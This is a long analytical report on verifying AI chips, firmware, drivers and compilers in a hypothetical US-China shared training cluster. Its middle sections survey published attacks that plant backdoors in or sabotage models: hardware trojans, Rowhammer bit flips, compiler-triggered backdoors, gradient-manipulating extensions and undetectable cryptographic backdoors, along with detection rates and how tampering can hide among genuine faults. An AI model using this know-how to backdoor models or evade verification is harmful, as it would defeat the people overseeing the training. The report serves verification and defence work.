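# Trusting chips, firmware and drivers on an AI training cluster shared by rival states

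## What each party must trust in a shared training cluster

A shared training cluster is a data centre in which two or more states train an artificial-intelligence (AI) model together, or one state trains a model while another watches. No rival states have built one. The idea comes from proposals to slow or end the contest between the United States and China over advanced AI. The chips, and the low-level software that controls them, would probably come from the firms of one side, the supplying party. The other side, the relying party, would depend on these chips and software while suspecting its partner of wanting to cheat.

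In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make the most direct proposal, which is for the two governments to pool talent and computing power in the world's best laboratory, train one base model there and fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version. They argue that a promise to share models would not be credible, because either country could secretly keep a better one. They do not specify whose chips the laboratory would use.

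The more modest arrangement is for each state to monitor the other's work. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a deal (Plan A) under which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies continue to train models, but in licensed data centres where each state's auditors inspect the other's work.

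In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable. They reason that joint institutions tend by design to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources, and they cite the European Coal and Steel Community as one precedent. That seems right for money, staff and electricity, but it is much less clear for processors, because nobody can tell by looking at a processor what it does with the data it receives.

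### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is an automated process that sets hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights and so produces the model's behaviour. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, so there is no code to debug when something goes wrong. A party relying on the finished model therefore cannot tell from reading its weights whether someone interfered with it.

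Training repeats the same steps for each batch of data. The model makes predictions, and a program measures how wrong they are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The cluster adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Thousands of accelerators (chips built for this arithmetic) share each step, exchange their partial results over a fast network, and typically wait until all the results are in. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state, so that a crash loses an hour of work instead of a month.

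The running example is a hypothetical training run that the United States and China jointly supervise in a third country. The run uses 20,000 American-designed accelerators for 60 days and saves a checkpoint every hour, for a total of 28.8 million accelerator-hours and 1,440 checkpoints. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. The United States is the supplying party and China is the relying party.

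### The layers and who supplies them

Each party must first trust the silicon. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a set of notes on how states might monitor chip production. Nvidia does not fabricate the chips itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor hold the weights during training. Two or three firms dominate the market for this memory, and Nvidia has a multiyear partnership with one of them, SK hynix of South Korea.

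The layers above the silicon are more American. Nvidia supplies the firmware, which is the software inside the device that starts and controls it; the driver, through which the server's operating system communicates with the accelerator; and the compiler, which turns a researcher's program into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes its CUDA platform as the foundation that runs on all its graphics processors. The company also sells networking equipment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue* lists NVLink, which connects accelerators, along with Ethernet and InfiniBand equipment.

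Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. It designs the Ascend accelerators, writes their software toolkit (CANN, its counterpart to CUDA) and builds the "supernodes" that house thousands of them. It is less clear who makes the chips. Epoch AI notes that many processor dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC, while the newer 950 should depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies by getting around export controls. TrendForce reports that Huawei has not disclosed where or how its new in-house memory is made, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* names the Chinese firm CXMT as its partner.

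So "American" and "Chinese" are loose labels for hardware. The dependence also runs both ways for data centre buildings. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturing for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. Some layers still give more power than others. A foundry can insert a hardware trojan, a hidden change to the circuit, only while making the chip, whereas whoever controls the firmware and driver can change what the chip does long after delivery by sending an update. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which maps the points of attack from design through manufacturing, concludes that no single countermeasure protects well enough.

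### What each side fears

One of three harms the relying party has to worry about is a covertly altered model. A chip or driver could change the data or the arithmetic below the level that the relying party's engineers can see, leaving the finished model with a weakness, or a hidden response to some trigger, that only the supplying party knows about. Suspicion of this kind already affects ordinary commerce. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. The centre mentions this alongside American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters.

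Another risk is theft of the weights. In a watched run, the model belongs to one side, so theft means the other side taking a copy. In a joint run, both sides expect a copy, so theft means taking the model early or evading agreed conditions, such as safety tests before use. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names stealing intellectual property and sabotaging AI systems as the aims that China or Russia might have in Western data centres. A Chinese planner could suspect the United States of the same two aims in a cluster of 20,000 American accelerators.

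The relying party must also trust that the supplying party cannot switch off the cluster. It might have committed two months and a large part of its AI programme to the run when the chips stop during an unrelated dispute. Some proposals openly include an off switch. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a scheme in which American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. This is tolerable because each side could stop the other's chips. In the example, however, all the accelerators are American, so a switch hidden in their firmware would give only one side leverage.

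The supplying party, in turn, fears first that it will reveal too much about its chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that hardware for verification could require deep knowledge of existing chips, which states may regard as too sensitive to share with a rival. The rival could use that knowledge to find flaws as well as to copy the chips, and any flaw that Chinese inspectors found in the example cluster would also exist in every American data centre with the same chips.

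The supplying party may also doubt that it should provide the computing power at all. Anthropic argues that limited computing power holds back China's otherwise world-class laboratories. Anyone in Washington who accepts that will see the shared cluster as a concession even if no one cheats. Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal.

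### Who holds the site

These fears depend on who hosts the cluster, meaning who physically controls the building. The relying party is in its weakest position when the supplying party is also the host. Its rival made the chips and can also open the racks at night, replace a board or cut the power, while the relying party's inspectors can enter only with the host's permission. The supplying party's trade secrets, meanwhile, stay almost entirely under its own control.

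If the relying party is instead the host, it can guard the doors and control every cable that leaves the building, which makes it much harder to smuggle weights out or send a hidden command in. But it still doesn't know what is inside the chips just because it holds them. The supplying party also has to worry that the host will take accelerators apart, or keep all 20,000 when the 60 days are over.

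Putting the cluster in a third country takes physical control away from both rivals, but both must then trust the host. As a sovereign state, the host can deny entry, seize the machines or give in to pressure from a powerful neighbour. The host does not have to be neutral. Plan A, in Forethought's account, puts American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side can destroy the other's machines if the deal fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses mutually trusted data centres for a much smaller job, rerunning portions of a state's declared work, and calls the requirement a tall order even for that.

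Moving the cluster changes who can touch it. The firmware is the same in all three places.

### Supervising a run together

Most technical work assumes that one state is checking another's cluster. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to establish what models, data and code a state has used, without exposing them, when that state may be determined to conceal a violation. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls the two roles prover and verifier. The prover owns and operates the hardware and may be breaking the rules, while the verifier demands evidence and may be trying to steal the prover's secrets. Much of the design effort goes into letting the verifier check compliance without learning those secrets.

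In a jointly supervised run, both parties can know the code and the data before the first step, so the remaining question is whether the cluster carried out exactly that computation. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* includes this among the claims states might want to verify.

A joint run also creates a difficulty that inspection does not. Under inspection, the prover is entitled to its own model and may copy it freely. In a joint run, neither party should be able to alter the model or take it alone, so each has to be both prover and verifier. For a project led by the United States and its allies, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights, distributing the parts among the founding members, and requiring two thirds of them to agree before anyone can decrypt. With two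 parties, both would have to agree. That would protect a checkpoint in storage, but ordinary accelerators have to multiply the actual weights during the run, so the supplying party's chips would hold the model in usable form for 60 days.

Hash commitments help with the narrower task of detecting changes to the record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with the common function SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. If both parties store the fingerprint of every hourly checkpoint as the run proceeds, neither can later pass off a different checkpoint as the original. The whole record takes up about 46 kilobytes. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a trillion unpredictable weights, though an opponent could identify a short, guessable file by hashing guesses until one matched. The commitment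 shows which checkpoint the cluster saved, but a sabotaged checkpoint also has a valid hash. The parties need other evidence, such as rerunning that hour on other machines, to show that honest training produced the checkpoint.

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. If China relies on the cluster's own report that it ran the agreed code, that base includes all 20,000 accelerators and their firmware, drivers, compiler and network. A signed report from the chips (remote attestation) does not remove the need for this trust, because it depends on keys and circuits that the supplying party provides. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of relying on a chip's built-in security features.

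Cankaya would therefore leave the fast hardware untrusted and move the critical checks into very small devices that do little more than hash, compare and control the flow of information. This follows from the rule that a party should never trust a processor it did not fabricate and assemble at home, even after inspection. Taken literally, the rule means the United States could not trust most of Nvidia's chips either, since they come from Taiwan.

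### Cheats who must not be caught

Nobody can build a cluster in which cheating is physically impossible for the state that designed the chips. Cankaya's way out is to assume a covert adversary, a concept from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell: a party that will cheat, but only if it expects to get away with it. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

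*p* × *C* > *G*.

The defender now only has to make *p* large enough, rather than stop every attempt, and a small number of random checks can do that when the cheat has to act often. Suppose the two parties reliably recheck 30 of the 1,440 hours in the example, chosen at random afterwards. A supplying party that interfered in 100 of those 1,440 hours would face about an 89% chance of detection. If it needed only one hour, the chance would be about 2%. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how long a useful alteration takes, which the supplying party can find out in private by rehearsing on identical chips that it owns.

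The cost *C* is also uncertain because, as Cankaya concedes, the cause of a mismatch is not obvious. It may be sabotage, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a bug in the checking software. Deterrence fades if the parties excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if they treat every one as a violation. Cankaya wants them to measure the typical false alarms beforehand and agree on a procedure for investigating the rest.

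Of the three harms, the model fits covert alteration best, because a hidden weakness loses most of its value once the relying party knows to look for it. Stolen weights keep their value after discovery, so only the penalty can deter the thief. The model fits poorly when a government switches off the cluster during a crisis, because that government is not trying to hide anything.

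## What tampered hardware or low-level software can do to a training run

Researchers have altered AI models by tampering with the accelerator's circuits, its memory, the compiler and the software that runs the training. Their experiments give some idea of what the supplying party could do in the running example. But the models were mostly image classifiers small enough to fit on a laptop, and most of the attacks changed a finished model rather than one in training.

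An attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model still does well on ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

### A trojan inside the accelerator

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a hardware trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. They ran the design on a reprogrammable chip with an already trained model for recognising traffic signs. An accelerator has too little internal memory to hold a whole model, so it loads the weights a portion at a time. The trojan compared the incoming memory addresses with a stored list and, on a match, replaced the real weights with malicious ones before the calculation began.

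In one experiment, a hardware trojan replaced 30 of a model's weights inside the chip. The system then read stop signs as right-of-way signs about 78% of the time when they carried a trigger pattern covering 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the clean model on that chip. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and no slower. Because the weights never changed outside the chip, a hash of the model file would still have matched.

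However, the attacker needs access twice. Whoever designs an accelerator doesn't know which models it will run, so this trojan stays dormant until someone obtains the finished model, works out which weights to replace and loads the replacements into the chip. This is a serious obstacle for a criminal, but a smaller one for a supplying party that also issues firmware updates. Training also makes the attack harder, because every step changes the weights and stored replacements soon become outdated.

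### Flipped bits and a changed instruction

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge. A program that reads the same row of memory cells fast enough can disturb neighbouring rows and flip bits in them, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on the Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. It reported only eight flips, but some fell on the top exponent bit of a 16-bit number, where a flip typically multiplies a weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655.

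One such flip cut the accuracy of five trained image models from 57–80% to about 0.1%. The attackers had to run their own program on the same card but did not need to target a particular weight. They randomly moved the model's data in memory between attempts, and within eight attempts the models had lost an average of more than 99% of their accuracy.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which program can reach which part of the card's memory. Their program could then read and write all of that memory. They left the weights alone and disabled a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. The same five finished models again dropped to about 0.1% accuracy, while their running time changed by less than 7%. A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and users cannot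 normally inspect library code once it is in the card's memory. This attack did require knowing the victim's versions of PyTorch (a common AI framework) and cuBLAS, so that the attackers could find the right instruction beforehand.

Both teams assumed that the card's owner had switched off error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let the memory repair a single flipped bit. That assumption now matters less because Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced flips that ECC cannot repair. On four workstation cards, they produced up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, including 387 pairs that ECC would detect and two triples that it would miss.

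All these cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the accelerators in large training clusters use high-bandwidth memory. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on the one such accelerator it tested, Nvidia's A100. Rowhammer is also a technique for outsiders; the firm that writes a card's firmware already has privileged access to the card and would not need it. The experiments are more useful for showing how small a change can ruin a model.

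### Compilers that change the model

Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can alter a model. Compilers reorder arithmetic to make it faster, and because computers round their results, a different order gives slightly different answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of less than a millionth. They then built models that amplify these differences to activate a backdoor, which responds to a trigger in the input. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with any of three unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time on all six models tested.

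The attacker has to prepare the finished model and know roughly how compilers will treat it. In a joint run, that would mean sabotage by whoever wrote the model code, which the relying party can read. But the result shows that two governments could approve the same model file and still run something other than what they approved. Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had prepared for an attack. They started from inputs on which the model's two leading answers were nearly tied, which makes this finding less serious than it sounds.

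Tampering is easier through a compiler. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which a compromised compiler adds a hidden branch to the finished model while compiling it. The branch does not depend on the weights, so the attacker does not need to know them. An audit of the source code cannot reveal the branch. The survey compares the attack to the compiler trojan of Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. In 1984 he showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs, and into new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code.

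### Changes that stay in the weights

These attacks mostly end when the model leaves the machine. Warnecke's 30 malicious weights exist only inside the chip, and ImpNet's branch exists only in the compiled program. If China took its copy of the jointly trained weights home, compiled the model with its own tools and ran it on Huawei accelerators, neither attack would carry over. Interference during training is more serious for a shared run because the cluster saves the result in the checkpoint.

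In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip 11 to 49 bits in a model's weights during fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that adapts an existing model to a new task. The resulting backdoors worked 97.8% of the time on average, survived further fine-tuning and reduced the models' ordinary accuracy by about 0.1%. The team flipped the bits in server memory, not on a GPU.

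The attackers could not read the weights they were altering, and those weights kept changing. So they first fine-tuned their own copies of the same public base model and searched for bit flips that planted the backdoor in all of them. They then applied several rounds of flips during the real run so that later training would not erase the effect. They had to know the base model, the task and a small part of the data, but not settings such as the learning rate.

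In the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, both countries would have the same base model. If China fine-tuned its own version on American chips, the United States could first test its tampering on that exact base model.

The other training experiment, *(A)iSpy* by Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), needed no rehearsal. It used a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs training on different kinds of hardware. The extension could read and change the gradients before the software used them to update the weights. An accomplice added an image with a faint hidden mark, the trigger, to the training data. When the extension detected the trigger, it fed that image into many later batches and enlarged its gradient, so that the model learned as though a fifth of the data carried the trigger.

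With the extension installed, a single marked image was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time. Without it, even poisoning 0.5% of a standard image collection produced success rates of only 0.9% and 10% with two well-known trigger types. Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension. The extension needed no advance knowledge of the model, its settings or its data, because it could read what it needed during training.

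Needing an accomplice to add marked data would limit an ordinary attacker. In a joint run, both parties would presumably contribute data, so the supplying party could add the marked data itself. The relying party could read every document in the dataset without recognising the mark. But Rahaman and colleagues planted these backdoors only in image classifiers, using tiny changes to pixel values as the mark. Text has no pixels, and whether a similar signal would work in a large language model's training data remains untested.

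### Which layers can aim

Arguably, the relying party should worry less about the silicon than about the software directly above it. A circuit that multiplies matrices receives numbers with nothing to indicate whether they belong to a language model or a weather forecast, let alone which of them affect the model's answers about, say, Taiwan. Such a circuit could easily spoil a result but would have difficulty steering it toward a chosen outcome. Firmware, drivers and compilers can read the program and write to memory, so they could be used to find the right place to intervene.

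The experiments with blind changes support this. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit flips ruined a small language model in 26 of 500 trials and left it close to normal in most of the others. None of those outcomes is much use to a saboteur who wants a particular hidden behaviour. Even earlier attacks that chose their bits carefully mostly degraded the whole language model without controlling specific outputs, according to *TFL* (2026), which presents a more targeted method.

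In *GPUBreach*, changing randomly chosen branches in cuBLAS achieved nothing useful to an attacker in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours. A search that used the structure of the code took less than two hours to find a branch that did damage when changed. But that change made the model get nearly everything wrong, which the engineers on a joint run would notice immediately.

But some low-level attacks did target a specific result. Warnecke's circuit made a model read stop signs as one chosen sign. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports flipping bits in real memory to put backdoors in finished image models, which worked up to 95% of the time. *DeepVenom* targeted a model during training without reading its weights. In each case, people worked out what to change elsewhere, using a copy of the model or a closely related one, and then sent the result to the hardware.

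So the argument holds only if nobody can instruct the circuit later. This suggests that in the example run, the parties should freeze the firmware and drivers before choosing the random numbers that set the model's starting weights, so that nobody can prepare the chips for the exact weights that will pass through them. An attacker could still use the training data, which has to enter the cluster, and *(A)iSpy* used such data to send a message to the tampered component.

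### Faults that nobody intended

Chips can also produce wrong results when no one has tampered with them. In silent data corruption, a processor returns an incorrect answer and reports no error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large runs to hidden manufacturing defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that a fault can resemble harmless rounding noise, or it can cause sudden jumps in the model's error and throw the training off course. The faults that resemble noise matter more here. The 2025 study found that the error measured during training can look much the same while the weights drift away from the values that correct hardware would have produced. Engineers who watch only the error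 curve would miss this drift, whether a bad chip or a hostile government caused it.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that Meta found silent corruption in about one in 1,000 of its machines. At that rate, two or three of the example cluster's 2,500 servers, with eight accelerators each, would be defective. The paper puts the expected rate in large training runs at one event every one to two weeks, which would be roughly four to nine events over the 60 days of the example run. These counts can include only the faults that somebody noticed.

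A saboteur who needed only a few alterations could hide them among genuine faults. If the relying party found a wrong result, the supplying party could blame a worn-out chip, and that explanation would usually be true.

Automatic detectors miss many errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected errors into the training of two small language models. Its detector caught 71% of them in one model and 63% in the other, but just over 40% when an error affected only ten numbers at a time. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would produce about 60 false alarms, far more than the number of genuine faults, though a rate based on a single alarm is unreliable. The injected errors imitated accidents, whereas a saboteur could test alterations against the same detector until one went undetected.

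Altenbernd and colleagues recommend recomputing the latest step whenever a detector raises an alarm, which worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. This is a good remedy for a passing fault, but a chip with a trojan could alter the recomputation in the same way, so the parties would need to repeat the step on hardware from another source.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, examining a finished model can fail to reveal a backdoor. The relying party therefore can't just examine the model and ignore how the cluster behaved, although that would be much simpler.

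One method can add a backdoor to any classifier. It hides a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Testers without the key could query the model for years with practically no chance of finding such an input, because they would have to forge a signature. Someone who can read the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

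In random-feature learning, a program calculates a fixed set of randomly chosen features from each input and then trains a simple classifier on them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a saboteur training such a model could follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and leave a backdoor that testers could not feasibly detect, even with both the weights and the training data.

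Large language models do not work this way, so the stronger proof does not apply to them directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also argues that backdoors planted through training data lack cryptographic protection. One possible defence is to remove a backdoor without finding it first, which Goldwasser and three co-authors studied in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Still, if the relying party's experts search the weights and find nothing, that does not generally guarantee that the model is clean.

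If the parties cannot tell from the weights whether someone tampered with the run, they need a record of how the weights were produced, including the code, the order of the data, the random numbers and the checkpoints. They can use the hash commitments described earlier to detect later changes to this record, and they can rerun parts of the training elsewhere to test whether the cluster followed it.

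Random numbers need more care than they usually get. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) attacked image-generating models through a tampered random-number generator while leaving the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. In a joint run, neither side alone should choose the seed, the starting number from which the software derives the others. Each side could pick a secret number and share its hash. After exchanging hashes, they could reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed, which would be unpredictable as long as at least one side had picked at random. A tampered generator could still ignore the agreed seed, but a rerun on untampered hardware would then give different results.

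### Leaking the weights or stopping the run

A component that handles the weights can easily read them. *GPUBreach* copied weights from the memory of a GPU serving a language model. Getting two terabytes of weights out of the building is harder, and the hidden channels in *(A)iSpy* are far too small for it. They conceal the settings of a training run, typically a few dozen bits, in the finished weights or in the model's answers to certain innocent-looking prompts. A rival would be interested in those settings in a watched run, but in a joint run both sides already know them.

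An encryption key is a more worrying target because it may be only 32 bytes long. In another test, *GPUBreach* recovered the private key from an Nvidia cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. If the parties kept encrypted checkpoints outside the cluster, a thief with access to one would need to smuggle out only the key.

A compromised accelerator can also endanger the server it is installed in. Nvidia's driver accepted many values from the GPU without checking them, and researchers used this to gain full control of the host computer, even with the standard protection against rogue devices switched on. Supplying its own servers and operating system would therefore protect the relying party less than it might hope if it had to install the other side's accelerators and driver.

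Stopping the run takes much less skill. With ECC on, *GPUThor* crashed an A6000 about once an hour, and the card stayed unusable until someone reset it. In a large run, one failed card can hold up thousands of others waiting for its results.

A deliberate slowdown through the firmware might go unrecognized, unlike an open shutdown, because large clusters break down often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. At that rate, the example run would have about 570. With hourly checkpoints, each interruption would lose half an hour of work on average, or nearly 12 days in total. If the supplying party caused another 60, the run would lose 30 more hours, and the relying party would see a failure rate about 10% higher than it expected.

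## Searching finished chips for hidden circuits

Before the run begins, the relying party could try to rule out tampered silicon by taking some of the accelerators apart and comparing their circuits with the design. Unlike firmware, a finished circuit does not change with updates, so the result stays valid as long as nobody swaps or edits the chips. Researchers have tried this on real chips and found most of the changes they were looking for. But those chips were far simpler than an AI accelerator, and the researchers trusted the chips' designers.

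### Where a trojan can enter

Engineers begin designing a chip by writing code in a specialised language to describe what the circuit should do, often combining their own work with blocks licensed from other firms. Design tools turn this code into a network of logic gates, position the gates and route the wires between them. This produces the layout, a file that specifies the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the same pattern onto each chip. The chips then go into packages, which protect them and connect them to the rest of the machine.

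Someone could add a trojan at any of these steps. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that different teams probably handle each step, even within one company, so a rogue engineer on any team could add one. A licensed block may already contain a trojan, and a compromised design tool can add one, much as a compromised compiler can add a hidden branch to a model. A trojan added this early becomes part of the official layout.

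Engineers use simulations and mathematical proofs to check chip designs before manufacture, and this takes a lot of labour. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models could take over some of this work. Its case study concentrates on a single control module in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia.

An attacker at the foundry has less freedom. The layout contains shapes rather than readable code, so the attacker must work out which shapes matter and then make a change that fits the existing design.

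Attackers can also tamper with chips or replace them during packaging and shipping. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes how they can edit a finished circuit with a focused ion beam. It also cites a United States Senate committee that in 2012 counted more than 1,800 suspected cases of counterfeit parts in military equipment, including some in the mission computers of fighter jets. Counterfeiters usually want money rather than secrets, but a saboteur could use the same route.

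Some packages combine several smaller dies, called chiplets, on a shared base that carries the wiring between them. *InterPUF* (2026) treats both the chiplet vendors and the packaging plant as potential attackers, and proposes authenticating each chiplet by its physical quirks. This can expose a substituted chiplet, but a genuine one with a trojan in its design would pass.

### Two trojans built to escape detection

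Foundries control how silicon conducts by implanting small amounts of other elements, called dopants. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the type of dopant in a few places can make a gate give the same output whatever its input. The wires and the outlines of the transistors don't change, so ordinary images of those layers still match the layout.

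Researchers designed a trojan for the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which scrambles 256 random bits to produce its output. The trojan held all but 32 of those bits constant, leaving about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker's computer to try them all. The output still passed a standard suite of randomness tests, and the attack could also get past the generator's built-in self-test. Another of their trojans left every logical result correct and changed only the power consumption of two gates, but someone who knew what to measure could use that change to recover a secret key.

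Becker and colleagues concluded that optical inspection cannot guarantee that a chip is free of trojans. In response, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope or a focused ion beam could distinguish the dopant types on a chip made for the experiment. A dopant trojan that escapes an ordinary inspection can therefore still be found with these tools.

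Dopant trojans can only alter existing gates, which makes it hard to build an elaborate trigger, and a trojan without one may misbehave during factory testing. Elaborate triggers normally need hundreds of extra gates, which are easier to see. According to Yang and colleagues, an attacker therefore has to trade off hiding from inspection against hiding from tests.

Their own trojan, A2, largely avoids this trade-off. It replaces those hundreds of gates with a capacitor and a few transistors that take up the space of one gate. Each time a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor gains a little charge, which slowly leaks away. Normal programs rarely switch the chosen wire, so the capacitor stays almost empty. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills and changes the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. The program then has full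 control of the processor.

Yang and colleagues had a small open-source processor manufactured with this trojan, A2, inside. The attack worked on the finished chips, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not set it off. Digital simulations cannot reproduce the trigger, because it depends on a gradually rising voltage rather than on zeros and ones. Under a microscope, however, A2 appears as an extra gate in a space that should be empty, and later researchers were good at finding such gates.

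### Forty changes on four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the central public test. A red team made hidden changes and a blue team tried to find them, using four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). These sizes are labels for successive manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits.

Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, and nobody could add a trojan to them once they were made. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he instead altered the design files so that they no longer matched the unmodified chips. The blue team's task was unchanged, since it still had to find every difference between the files and the chips without knowing where to look.

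Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. Filler cells, which compute nothing, occupy the gaps. On each chip, the red team simulated adding four logic cells where the file showed only filler and replacing six other logic cells with different ones. It made 40 changes in total among 3.4 million cells.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer. The team then photographed it with a scanning electron microscope, joined the images and lined them up with the design file. To find added cells, the team's software looked for vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots and should be absent from filler cells. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

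| Feature size | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. It missed three replacements, all on the 28 nm chip, and wrongly flagged 517 cells, or about one in 6,600. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. On the smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

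This is a good result for the inspectors, especially since the imaging took only a day or two per chip. But the red team chose its positions at random, whereas a saboteur would look for the swaps that are hardest to see. It was also unclear why the 28 nm chip was more difficult. Puschner and colleagues suggested better microscopes and software, which would help only if the altered cells looked different.

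### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to settle this. For each type of cell, they aligned up to 50 examples to average out random noise and recorded where the vias were. They then scored how closely the vias matched between cells with the same width but different functions, with 1 meaning that all the vias matched.

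The average pair of cells had a similarity score between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. The cells themselves were therefore more alike on the newest chip, so sharper images would not fully solve the problem. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip had identical via patterns, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. The 65 nm chip had no identical pair, but its most similar pair scored 0.97.

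Most of these look-alikes compute opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions". A saboteur can use them because chips make many yes-or-no decisions, and one inversion in the right place turns a no into a yes.

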